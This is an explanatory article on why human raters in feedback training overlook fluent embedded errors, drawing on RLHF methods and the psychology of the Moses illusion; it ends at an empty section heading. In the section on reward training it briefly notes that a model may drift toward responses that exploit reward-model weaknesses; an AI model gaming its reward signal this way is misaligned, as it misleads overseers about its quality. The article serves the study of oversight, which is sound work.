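# Why human raters miss embedded errors and what it means for feedback training

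## What do human raters do in feedback training, and what is an embedded error?

Companies that build chatbots pay people to read the chatbots' responses and judge which are better, then train the language models on those judgements. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its results depend on how carefully the raters read. Readers often accept a text that contains a false detail even though they know the truth, a lapse psychologists have studied since 1981. For example, many people don't notice the error when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's.

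Suppose a rater sees the question "How did Apollo 11 get to the Moon and back?" and two responses of about two hundred words each. Response A is correct but a little dry. Response B is better organized and explains what each part of the spacecraft was for, but it has the crew lifting off from Houston on 16 July 1969. The date is right, but the rocket left from Florida, and Houston was the site of mission control. The rater has a few minutes to choose the better response and write a one-sentence justification. A rater who notices the error will probably pick A, while one who misses it will pick B and give a justification that looks sensible.

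The example is invented, but real tasks look much like it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA gathered about 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair independently, on a scale running from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. NVIDIA encouraged them to search the web for facts and barred them from using language models. Other raters have had narrower criteria or less time. In 2023 a contractor had to compare two responses about the latest news on a Florida law and rate them for helpfulness and relevance, according to Fortune (2023). A response with a wrong date could still score well on both. Contractors who graded Google's chatbot Bard that year sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s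 AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

### From a choice to a training signal

Most later descriptions of feedback training follow a method from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts.

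Next, the contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A language model can produce different responses to one prompt because it picks each next word with some randomness. The researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which should be higher for responses the contractors would prefer.

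In the last step no person rated anything. The first model responded to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model so that high-scoring responses became more likely. Developers usually hold this step back with a penalty. What they maximise is

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and τ sets how much it counts. Without the penalty, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain, the model may drift towards responses that exploit weaknesses of the reward model and are no better.

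To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, it is about 73%, and if A is ahead by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. When a rater picks the Apollo response with the better structure, training raises the score of that whole response, including the part about Houston, relative to the other one.

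The formula assumes that one number can represent everything a rater cares about, so enough clarity can make up for a falsehood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats this as a local approximation to a complicated process and does not claim that human values are really a single quantity. The formula also uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would change nothing. A comparison therefore cannot show that both responses are bad. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision in September 2026, notes that in practice the chosen response is often incorrect and merely better than the alternative on the screen.

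The formula also treats all raters as interchangeable, although they differ in expertise and attention, as Liu and colleagues note. It makes inconsistent choices most likely when two responses are close in value, which describes someone hesitating between two good summaries fairly well. It fits the Apollo case badly, because a rater who noticed the Houston error sees a large gap between the responses, while one who missed it sees no gap or a reversed one.

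Some developers skip the reward model and use methods such as direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. This method uses the same formula and human choices, so a rater's misreading of a response still affects training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a remark that Willison (2024) reposted, called the reward model "just a vibe check", a stand-in for what looks good to people.

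### Where people still do the rating

Much of this work no longer involves people. A computer can test whether a program runs or whether a calculation is right, and in those fields developers now reward the model for passing the test. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on the people who produce training data, software engineering was the exception where models could learn by trial and error, because few other activities give such clear feedback. No objective test can settle whether a financial analysis is good, so AI companies have paid professionals to write example responses and long lists of criteria for judging other responses. This moves some of the human work from choosing between responses to defining what makes one good.

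AI systems now also do much of the comparing. According to Lambert, one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early large-scale case, a model compares responses against written principles, and its choices replace the human ones. Developers can even run a stage called RLHF without collecting any new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, took prompts from an older human-rated dataset, ignored its labels and used an existing public reward model for all the scoring.

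It is hard to tell how much the leading companies still rely on human rating. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as depending heavily on RLHF but disclosing little about the process. Lambert thinks the exact mix of human and AI labels behind current models is unknown, but reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and still need people to establish the correct answers in evaluations. The most direct recent evidence comes from leaked documents described by Cox (2026) in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. He found that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of responses. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review.

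Replacing human raters with AI judges does not solve the problem either. Google warns in its own guidance that such judges can favour longer responses and miss incorrect ones, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) also raises the risk that a judge trained on human choices will inherit human biases. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found with six models and ten datasets that AI annotators can sometimes replace people. But their test compares AI annotations with human ones, so it would not reveal a mistake that most people make.

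### What counts as an embedded error

Liu and colleagues use a real rated pair as their running example. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred the other model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The error makes up the entire first response, so a rater who knows the right name can hardly miss it.

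An embedded error is a mistake inside a response that is fluent and mostly correct. It may be a wrong name or number, a faulty line in an otherwise working program, or a step in an argument that does not follow. Houston is an embedded error. Such errors are awkward for raters because everything around them gives good reason to like the response.

People miss such errors for at least three reasons, and the Apollo response can supply a case of each.

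Suppose a response says the lunar module sped up to begin its descent, when in fact it had to slow down. A rater who doesn't know orbital mechanics has no basis for judging the claim and may not even suspect that it needs checking. This is a *knowledge gap*, meaning that the rater lacks the fact or skill needed to catch the error. Companies sometimes ask raters to work despite such gaps. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told contractors who rated its Gemini model to stop skipping prompts that required specialised knowledge and to rate the parts they understood.

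The Houston error is different because many raters know that the Moon rockets left from Florida and would say so at once if asked. A rater who knows this but reads past the error shows *knowledge neglect*, the failure to use what one knows to reject a false statement.

Now suppose the text says the crew brought home 31 kilograms of lunar rock. The true figure is about 21.5, which few people know but a web search turns up in seconds. A rater who accepts the number without searching has made a *skipped check*, as has one who could have run the code or opened the cited source but didn't. Raters don't always skip checks out of laziness. In a survey of 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report, more than half of those given an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work. In the same survey, 87% reported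 regularly getting tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey covered several kinds of data work, and a union that campaigns for these workers helped run it, so the percentages are best read only as a sign that both problems are common.

These categories can overlap. A rater who neither knows the weight of the rocks nor looks it up has a knowledge gap and has also skipped a check. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. More time and a search engine help a rater check the 31 kilograms. They help much less when a rater cannot follow the physics and needs a colleague with the right training or some other expert help. A retired flight engineer with an hour to spare could still miss the Houston error, so addressing knowledge neglect requires changing how the rater reads, perhaps by having them judge one claim at a time.

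In all three cases, the record contains only the rater's preference for B. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to test what the rater knew and log what the rater looked up.

Knowledge gaps are likely to widen as models take on harder work. *Scalable oversight* is the general term for methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge reliably unaided. In one such method, a second AI system points out possible faults, which the person then checks.

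### Counting what raters catch

In a made-up example, 40 of 200 responses contain an error. A rater reads the responses one at a time and marks any that seem to contain one.

| | Marked as containing an error | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an embedded error | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Correct | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

The *detection rate* is the share of errors that the rater notices, here 20 out of 40, or 50%. A *false alarm* is a correct response that the rater marks as an error. Here the rater does this for 16 of the 160 correct responses, a rate of 10%. *Error prevalence* is the share of reviewed responses that contain an error, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a rater who marked every response as an error would catch all the errors.

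As errors become rarer, a smaller share of the rater's marks are right, even if the rater reads just as well. If the model improves until only 10 of the 200 responses contain an error, the rater, at the same two rates, catches 5 errors and raises 19 false alarms. Only 5 of the 24 marks are then right, compared with 20 of 36 before, so anyone who acts on the marks will mostly be correcting responses that had no error.

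Ordinary preference data do not provide these figures. A rater who prefers the Houston response may have spotted the mistake and decided that the better structure outweighed it, while a rater choosing at random would pick the response without the mistake half the time. Agreement between raters doesn't provide the figures either. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement for their dataset, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but five raters who all overlooked the Houston mistake would also agree perfectly. Part of that agreement comes from filtering, because the team kept only the three ratings closest to one another for each pair. If four of five raters preferred B and the fifth noticed the Houston mistake and chose A, the team would usually drop the fifth rating along with one other.

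## Why do readers overlook errors they have the knowledge to catch?

In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people questions, four of which contained a wrong but related term. One asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). The researchers warned people that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, and checked whether each person knew the relevant facts. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people who knew the facts still gave the illusory answer ("two", in the Moses case) 52.3% of the time.

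The safer figure is about half, although popular accounts often put it at about 80%. The higher figure can't be the rate for the whole experiment. It may be the rate for the Moses question alone, but Speckmann and Unkelbach report only the average over the four questions, as does Büttner's doctoral thesis *Moses and the Ark* (2002), which tabulates two decades of results.

Erickson and Mattson then turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked people to mark them true or false. The illusion rate fell to 26.5%. Büttner later compared the two formats directly and also found more illusions with questions. People seem to read a statement they have to judge more carefully than a question they have to answer. A rater comparing two chatbot responses reads mostly statements, but has to decide which response is better overall and may never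 consider whether each sentence is true.

In another experiment, Erickson and Mattson varied the wrong name. When they asked about Nixon's Ark, the illusion disappeared. According to Büttner's table, people still missed substitutes with a similar meaning about 33% of the time. They missed substitutes that only sounded similar 13.5% of the time, and nearly all of those errors came from one of the four items. (Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3% for this experiment, which looks like a mistake because it is exactly the figure from the earlier one.) So people take in enough about the name to reject an American president, but often not enough to reject another figure from the Old Testament.

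### Explanations that did not hold up

Readers seem to miss these errors rather than notice them and stay politely silent. Politeness is a plausible explanation because in conversation, someone who hears a friend mix up two names will often just answer the question the friend meant to ask. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes how Reder and Kusbit tested this explanation in 1991. They told some participants to take the questions literally and say "can't say" to any distorted one, and told others to ignore small mistakes and answer the gist. If people normally notice the error and then choose to overlook it, the literal task should be easier, because it leaves out the overlooking. But people were faster and more accurate when they answered the gist. In one experiment they got 76% right under the gist instructions and 57% under the literal ones, according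 to Büttner's table.

Speckmann and Unkelbach had reservations about this test because it assumes that people remember and follow the instructions. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and included "can't say" as an option in every question, so a student who noticed a distortion could choose the correct answer without awkwardness. The students still chose the illusory answer to 49% of the distorted questions. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the normal ones, which are in effect a detection rate and a false alarm rate. Other researchers have reduced the illusion by making participants suspicious, so politeness may still make people less watchful, but it doesn't explain why they miss an error when the correct answer is on the screen.

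Skimming doesn't seem to explain the illusion, although many people who fall for it say they didn't see the wrong word. Erickson and Mattson had participants read the questions aloud before answering, and the illusion persisted. Reder and Kusbit showed the questions one word at a time and recorded how long people spent on each word. If skimming caused the misses, people should have spent less time on "Moses" when they missed the error than when they caught it, but if anything they spent longer. Büttner notes that this counts against the skimming explanation only if reading time is a fair measure of how much attention a word gets. Still, the result suggests that the time a rater spends on the sentence about Houston would be poor evidence that the rater had checked it.

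Reder and Kusbit also tested whether people miss errors because they fail to recall the right fact in time, by having participants study the facts shortly before the test. For example, someone might read that Clark Kent becomes Superman when he changes in a phone booth, then be asked who he becomes when he changes in a toll booth. Studying made people faster and helped them answer more questions, but the illusion rate only fell from 35% to 31%, so people still missed errors when the facts were fresh in memory.

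Kamas and colleagues tested whether people miss errors because they find an answer before they finish checking the question. Some participants did not have to answer and only pressed one button for a distorted question and another for a normal one. They treated 38% of the distorted questions as normal, compared with 37% for participants who also had to answer. The group that only pressed buttons labeled more of the distorted questions correctly, but it had no "don't know" option and also raised more false alarms (11% against 5%). After accounting for false alarms, the researchers found no reliable difference in how well the two groups could tell distorted questions from normal ones.

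### Partial matching

Reder and Kusbit's remaining explanation was partial matching, the idea that people accept a sentence when enough of it overlaps with something in memory. Kamas and colleagues explained how this might happen by describing memory as a network of linked concepts. In their account, reading a word activates its concept, and the activation spreads to related ones.

In the Moses question, "animals", "each kind", "take" and "Ark" all activate the story of the Flood. "Moses" activates it too, though less directly, through what Moses and Noah have in common. Both are biblical characters and old men with beards, and both appear in stories about water. If the combined activation passes some threshold, the reader treats the Flood story as the one the question is about and retrieves the number of animals from it, without having to compare "Moses" with the name stored in the story.

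Kamas and colleagues also assume that activation is limited. A word unrelated to the story uses up activation that the other words could have passed on, which is why Nixon works so poorly as a substitute.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the question has 100 points of activation, shared equally among the four terms above and the name, and that the reader accepts the match at 90 points or more. The four terms pass on their full share. "Noah" also passes on its full share, but "Moses" passes on only 80% because some of his features, like parting the Red Sea, have nothing to do with the Ark.

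| Version of the question | Points from the other terms | Points from the name | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah | 80 | 20 | 100 | accepted |
| Moses | 80 | 16 | 96 | accepted |
| Nixon | 80 | 0 | 80 | rejected |
| MOSES in capitals, with a share of 25 points | 75 | 20 | 95 | accepted |
| Moses, when the reader has just been thinking of the Red Sea | 80 | 8 | 88 | rejected |

The last two rows correspond to real experiments. Kamas and colleagues found that people missed 25% of the distortions when the wrong word was in capitals, compared with 34% when it wasn't, even though the capitals directed them to the very word that was wrong. Part of the improvement came from people being more willing to call any question distorted. In one version of the experiment, capitals raised false alarms on normal questions from 4% to 9%. The remaining misses fit the partial-matching account, because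 capitals draw attention to everything about Moses, including all that he shares with Noah.

So the researchers tried drawing attention to the differences between Moses and Noah. Just before the distorted question, they asked some participants "What sea did Moses part?" Others got a question about something Moses and Noah have in common, or an unrelated question. The illusion rate was 30% after the question about the sea and 41% to 42% after the others, and false alarms did not go up. This is probably the best evidence for partial matching, because the researchers made a prediction that could have failed. Much of the other evidence comes from ruling out alternative explanations, and nobody has measured the threshold directly.

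The same reasoning would explain why the Houston error in the Apollo response is easy to miss. Houston is an American city with a major NASA centre, and it comes up in nearly every account of the mission. Saying the rocket lifted off from Paris would be like putting Nixon on the Ark. The plausible errors a good language model makes are likely to be closer to substituting Moses for Noah.

Kamas and colleagues argue that memory could hardly work without partial matching. Questions rarely use the same words in which someone learned a fact, and people's faces change from one meeting to the next. They cite the mnemonist S., studied by the psychologist Luria. S. remembered things exactly as he had met them and struggled to recognise faces and telephone voices because they kept changing. Most mismatches in everyday life are harmless, and a reader who stopped at each one would make little progress.

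### Good-enough reading

Readers can catch some errors without knowing anything about Noah or NASA. In 1993 Barton and Sanford published experiments that used the question "When an airplane crashes, where should the survivors be buried?" Anyone who knows the word "survivors" knows that survivors are alive, yet many people start discussing burial places.

Büttner's table shows how much the wording matters. In one experiment, 60% of people noticed the problem with burying "survivors". When Barton and Sanford asked about the injured, the wounded or the maimed instead, only 17.5% did, presumably because those words imply that someone is alive but that isn't central to their meaning. Only 23% objected to burying "the surviving dead", even though the phrase contradicts itself. Most people seem to have missed "surviving" because "dead" fits so well with burial.

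The situation described in the question also mattered. When it was a plane crash, between 26% and 46% of people noticed that survivors aren't buried, depending on the phrasing. When it was a bicycle crash, between 73% and 93% noticed. A plane crash brings to mind many deaths, so burial seems a natural topic, while a bicycle crash usually doesn't. Barton and Sanford concluded that people don't examine individual words closely when the overall situation gives them enough to answer the question.

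Psychologists call this *shallow processing*, or "good-enough" processing. The reader builds a rough meaning that will do for the task, without working out exactly what each word contributes. Ferreira and colleagues developed the good-enough account. According to the summary in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025), people process language in two ways at once. A quick process relies on rules of thumb, while another works through the sentence in detail. The quick process often finishes first, and its result may be wrong.

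Readers go back when a sentence stops making sense. Most people first read "The old man the boats" as a sentence about an old man, find that it has no verb, and start again until they see that "man" is the verb. An embedded error usually doesn't prompt this rereading because the sentence still makes sense, as the Apollo response does with Houston in it.

How closely people read also depends on the task. In 1997, Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans told some participants to be fast and accurate, and others to aim only for accuracy. Büttner reports illusion rates of 33% for the first group and 18% for the second, although the second group also raised more false alarms. In another of their experiments, the wrong term's similarity to the right one affected how fast people answered when it came early in a question, but not when it came at the end. According to Büttner, they interpreted this to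 mean that people had already understood the gist by then and processed the last words superficially or not at all. This difference between early and late words disappeared when people had to judge whether whole statements were true.

Baker and Wagner's 1987 study looks most like a rater's work of any in this literature. They gave people short informative passages and asked them to underline anything false. One sentence, for example, said that doctors let blood "with the aid of rats" instead of leeches. People caught 80% of errors in the main clause of a complex sentence and 69% of those in a subordinate clause, where writers tend to put background information. These rates are much higher than those for the Moses question, but the participants' only task was to look for errors. The gap between them also suggests that readers are more likely to miss a false detail in a subordinate clause,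 and the long explanatory sentences in chatbot responses contain many such clauses.

### Knowledge neglect

*Knowledge Neglect* (Marsh and Umanath, 2014) treats these lapses as failures to notice contradictions with stored knowledge. On this view, readers have the knowledge but fail to apply it. Partial matching is one explanation for why they miss the contradiction.

Missing the contradiction can also affect what people say they know a few minutes later. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, participants saw questions with the wrong name, the right name or no name. Later the researchers asked them directly for the names, with questions such as who took the animals on the Ark. People gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had seen it earlier, compared with 2.7% if they had seen the right name and 3.3% if they had seen neither. Among those who had seen the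 wrong name, the rate was 21.5% for the half of the questions that produced the most illusions. The researchers had assigned the questions at random, so the difference can't be due to ignorance. They expected the effect to fade with time.

Knowledge neglect is hard to separate from a knowledge gap because reading an error can change the answers people give later. If researchers quiz raters after the task and exclude questions about facts they don't know, they will also exclude some facts that raters knew before reading the false version. For example, a rater who misses an error giving Houston as the launch site, then names Houston in a quiz ten minutes later, might look ignorant even though the response supplied the wrong answer. Quizzing raters beforehand could tip them off about what to look for.

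The choice of method doesn't seem to change the main result much. Beucler and colleagues point out that when Speckmann and Unkelbach excluded the questions that people failed on a later quiz, the illusion rate fell only from 54% to 52%. Most of the illusions came from people who could still give the right fact afterwards.

### Does catching an error take slow thought?

Many psychologists have explained the Moses illusion with the distinction between fast and slow thinking that Daniel Kahneman made famous. Fast, intuitive thinking produces the answer "two". Slow, deliberate thinking could correct that answer, but it takes effort, so people often skip it and don't realize anything is wrong. Some evidence supports this explanation. People fall for the illusion more often when they have to do something else at the same time, and people with a larger working memory fall for it less.

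Beucler and colleagues tested this view by having people answer each question twice. In their first experiment, 100 American participants saw 20 multiple-choice questions on facts that most people in an earlier study knew. Ten of the questions were distorted, and the options always included "This question can't be answered in this form". Before each question, participants memorised the positions of four crosses in a grid. While holding the pattern in memory, they had five seconds to give the first answer that came to mind, and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They then recalled the pattern, saw the question again and took as long as they liked over a final answer. The researchers excluded trials in which someone missed the deadline or forgot the crosses, because that person might have deliberated before giving the first answer.

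People answered 89.1% of normal questions correctly at first and 92% after reflection, compared with 20.4% and 35.9% of distorted questions. They picked the illusory answer in 86% of their initial errors on distorted questions, so they were not just guessing under pressure.

A second experiment with another 100 people cut the deadline to four seconds and used a harder pattern. A third, with 200 people, put the fast and the unhurried questions in separate blocks. It also gave some participants close substitutes such as Moses and others more distant ones such as Goliath.

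| Experiment | Distorted questions right, fast | Distorted questions right, unhurried | Confidence when wrong on a distorted question (fast) | Confidence when right on a normal question (fast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.4% | 35.9% | 72.1% | 90.3% |
| Second, with more pressure | 13.3% | 34.4% | 70.7% | 87.0% |
| Third, close substitutes | 13.5% | 30.1% | 74.3% | 89.2% |
| Third, distant substitutes | 28.9% | 47.2% | 73.4% | 88.8% |

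Slow thought did much of the correcting, but some people saw the problem at once. In the first experiment, when people ended up with the right answer to a distorted question, they had already given it in the fast stage 46% of the time on average. This fell to 28% in the second experiment, where the researchers constrained the fast stage more tightly.

People also missed most of the errors when they had time to think. In the first experiment, they gave a wrong answer both times on 63% of the distorted questions, although they had unlimited time for the second answer and knew that some questions were unanswerable. They changed a wrong answer to the right one on only 17% of the distorted questions. A rater with more time would presumably catch more errors than one in a hurry, but these results give little reason to think that time alone would solve the problem.

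The confidence ratings are harder to reconcile with the older view. On that view, someone who answers "two" without noticing anything odd should be just as sure whether the question names Noah or Moses. In all three experiments, people were less sure when they had fallen for the illusion, by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, even in the fast stage. Beucler and colleagues conclude that both "two" and "Noah" come to mind quickly and compete. The stronger one decides the answer, and the closer they are in strength, the more doubt the person feels. This would explain why Goliath is easier to catch than Moses, since that name gives less support to the wrong answer.

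The details of this account are less secure than the basic finding. It predicts that people who fall for Goliath should feel more doubt than people who fall for Moses, because "Noah" should compete more strongly with Goliath. In the third experiment, however, their confidence was practically the same. The researchers also accept that they can't rule out deliberation in the four or five seconds available. A much shorter deadline would be hard to set, because people in the second experiment already missed the time limit or failed the memory task on almost a third of trials.

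Raters' doubts may not help much in finding the errors they miss, because much of the doubt in Beucler and colleagues' experiments came from people who went on to correct themselves. Those who stuck with the wrong answer had been only slightly less confident than people answering normal questions correctly, and in the first experiment that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out "don't know" answers. The researchers don't think the lower confidence means that people consciously noticed an error. On average, people who had just fallen for the illusion still rated their confidence above 70%.

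## What makes a reader more or less likely to notice, and what does this predict for raters?

Readers' own doubts are a poor guide to the errors they miss, so a company that wants more careful ratings has to change something else, such as the pay, the people it hires or how it sets the task. Psychologists have tested rough equivalents of most of these changes on the Moses illusion and found that some help a good deal, but money barely helps.

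### Paying for accuracy

If people miss errors because they don't make the effort to look, a reward should help. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in the last two of their four experiments, which had 914 participants in all. In the third, 315 students took the 40-question quiz described earlier. Everyone received €4 for taking part, and one group could earn nothing more. A second group gained 15 cents for each correct answer and lost 15 cents for each wrong one. For a third group the amount was 30 cents, so a perfect score was worth €12. Students lost no money for answering "don't know".

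The fourth experiment repeated this with 298 students and a clearer label for the correct answer to distorted questions. "Can't say" became "This question can't be answered in this form", because some students might have taken "Can't say" to mean "I don't know".

| Average out of 20 distorted questions | No bonus | Up to €6 | Up to €12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, illusory answers | 9.58 | 8.93 | 8.05 |
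| Third experiment, distortions caught | 7.95 | 8.61 | 8.93 |
| Fourth experiment, illusory answers | 8.24 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| Fourth experiment, distortions caught | 9.58 | 9.33 | 9.33 |

In the third experiment, the best-paid group gave 16% fewer illusory answers than the unpaid group. The researchers had planned to stop at 150 students if this trend appeared, but it became statistically significant only in the full sample. In the fourth experiment, the students playing for money caught slightly fewer distortions than the others, but the difference was not significant.

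When the researchers pooled both experiments, the drop in illusory answers was significant, but the number of correct answers had not changed. The students had mostly switched from wrong answers to "don't know", probably because skipping a question protected their winnings. Speckmann and Unkelbach calculated that they had paid about €4 on average for each illusory answer avoided. A rater who has to choose between two responses often can't skip, and may be able to show extra caution only by choosing "slightly better" instead of "much better".

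### Expertise

AI companies also hire specialists to rate responses in their own fields. This should help with knowledge gaps and could also reduce knowledge neglect, since specialists have met the basic facts of their field many times. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) tested graduate students in biology and history on questions from both subjects. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were searching for gold). The students knew to watch for errors as they answered.

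Experts in Cantor and Marsh's study fell for fewer distorted questions in their own subject than in the other subject tested, and were less likely to repeat those errors later. But they still missed some even when the wrong word was bold and underlined, so they probably hadn't overlooked it. Cantor and Marsh think that even experts often judge whether something is true by a quick rule of thumb, without retrieving the fact, because the rule usually gives the right answer.

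### How common the errors are

Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, varied how many questions were distorted. People missed many distortions regardless, but caught more when distortions were common. A reader who has just found an error presumably reads the next sentence more suspiciously. Suspicion may also cause more false alarms, as the capitals did in Kamas and colleagues' experiment.

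In many of these experiments, including those of Speckmann and Unkelbach, half the questions were distorted. Few people would use a chatbot that made errors at that rate, so raters probably have less reason to be suspicious than the participants did.

It also worsens the result in the earlier made-up example of 200 responses, where the rater caught half of the errors whether there were 40 or only 10. If the detection rate fell to 30% as errors became rarer, the rater would catch 3 of the 10 errors instead of 5.

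### The error and the sentence around it

Some errors are harder for any reader to catch, most clearly those where the wrong term is closely related to the right one. In a 1990 Dutch experiment that Büttner tabulates, Van Oostendorp and de Mul found that people accepted 29% of false statements with a closely related name and 16% of those with a more distant one.

Readers can confuse two terms in this way even when the terms aren't similar in meaning. In another experiment that year, Van Oostendorp and Kok first had people memorise word pairs. Some pairs linked a concept from a later statement with the wrong name in that statement, as if someone had learned "ark–Moses" before reading about the Ark. This raised the illusion rate from 30% to 44% for close names and from 17% to 32% for distant ones, which is about the normal rate for close names. Someone who has read a lot about Apollo has similarly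 seen Houston linked with the missions many times over the years.

People also miss errors when the wrong name sounds like the right one. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* asked people for the famous line that Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the Moon. People usually accepted such questions, although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. According to Büttner's table, people caught 91% of unrelated names, 70% of those related in meaning and 51% of those related in both meaning and sound. Büttner objects that "Armstrong" on its own is the right surname, so something other than the sound may have misled people. On either explanation, it would be easy for a rater to miss that a response mixes up two people with the same surname.

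The grammar of a sentence can also draw attention to an error or away from it. Brédart and Modolo tested French statements that began with the equivalent of "It was". "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" focuses on the wrong name, while "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark" focuses on the animals. People accepted 9.2% of the statements that focused on the error and 34.1% of the others, one of the largest effects in the literature. Brédart and Docquier found a similar gap, 13.5% against 31.7%, when they underlined and capitalised either the wrong word or another one. Büttner warns, however, that the emphasis may simply have made people readier to answer "false".

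Baker and Wagner's results also support this. In their passages, people caught fewer errors in subordinate clauses than in main ones, as the previous section described. When two clauses had equal weight and were joined by "and", people caught 78% of the errors in the first and 79% in the second. So people seem to miss more errors in subordinate clauses because the writer presents the false detail as background, not because it comes later in the sentence.

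Correct material around an error can make it harder to see. In a two-sentence version of their burial question, Barton and Sanford described an air crash with many survivors, then asked where they should be buried. In the basic version, 76% of people noticed the problem. When the description also included information relevant to choosing a burial place, only 49% did. Reder and Cleeremans varied how many words in a question pointed towards the stored fact. People who had to take the questions literally got 63% right with few such words and 34% with many.

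That last result is not entirely clear. When Reder and Kusbit used the same design in 1991, accuracy again fell, from 62% to 42%, but Büttner lists an illusion rate of 33% for both versions, calculated from only some of the participants. Some of the extra failures may therefore have been "don't know" answers.

### Ease of reading

Chatbots produce clean, well-organised text, and several psychologists have suspected that readers scrutinise such text less. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, gave 32 students two trivia questions, the second being the Moses question. Some students read them in black Arial and others in grey Brush Script, which imitates handwriting and is harder to read. In Arial, 15 of 17 students (88%) answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 (53%) in Brush Script. In a second experiment, they asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua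 in the Bible (it was Jonah who was swallowed). Of the 30 students who read the question in the easy font, 14 fell for it, compared with 7 of the 30 who read it in the hard one.

Song and Schwarz's explanation is that easy text feels familiar, and people trust the first answer that comes to mind when a question feels familiar. But their hard-to-read font also lowered accuracy on the other question in the first experiment, which asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. Only 53% of students reading Brush Script answered Switzerland, compared with 88% of those reading Arial. The font seems to have made students doubt their first answer whether or not it was right.

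The two experiments together tested only 92 students on one distorted question each, so the finding needed to be replicated. Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, registered their plan in advance and reran the first experiment online with 52 people. They excluded one person who didn't know about Noah and found the same pattern. In Arial, 23 of 25 people (92%) answered "two", compared with 18 of 26 (69%) in Brush Script. They report a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.075 for the same counts.

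There is much less support for a related claim, that hard-to-read fonts help people solve trick mathematics problems. An early experiment with 40 people suggested that they do, but *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 replication attempts, covering more than 7,000 people, and found no effect. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, even after accounting for people's skill with numbers.

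Results elsewhere are mixed. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) tested whether a hard-to-read font makes people less swayed by the way a choice is worded. Two studies found no reliable effect, but a larger third study found that it did. The font Sans Forgetica, which has slanted letters with gaps, was supposed to help people remember what they read. According to *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect*, several studies have found that it works no better than a normal font.

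These results don't directly refute Song and Schwarz, because noticing that Moses is the wrong man is a different task from solving a mathematics problem. But the evidence for their effect comes from a few small samples and two distorted questions. It would be unwise to assume that polished formatting hides many errors from raters, and even more unwise to make responses ugly in the hope of better ratings.

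### What a missed error leaves behind

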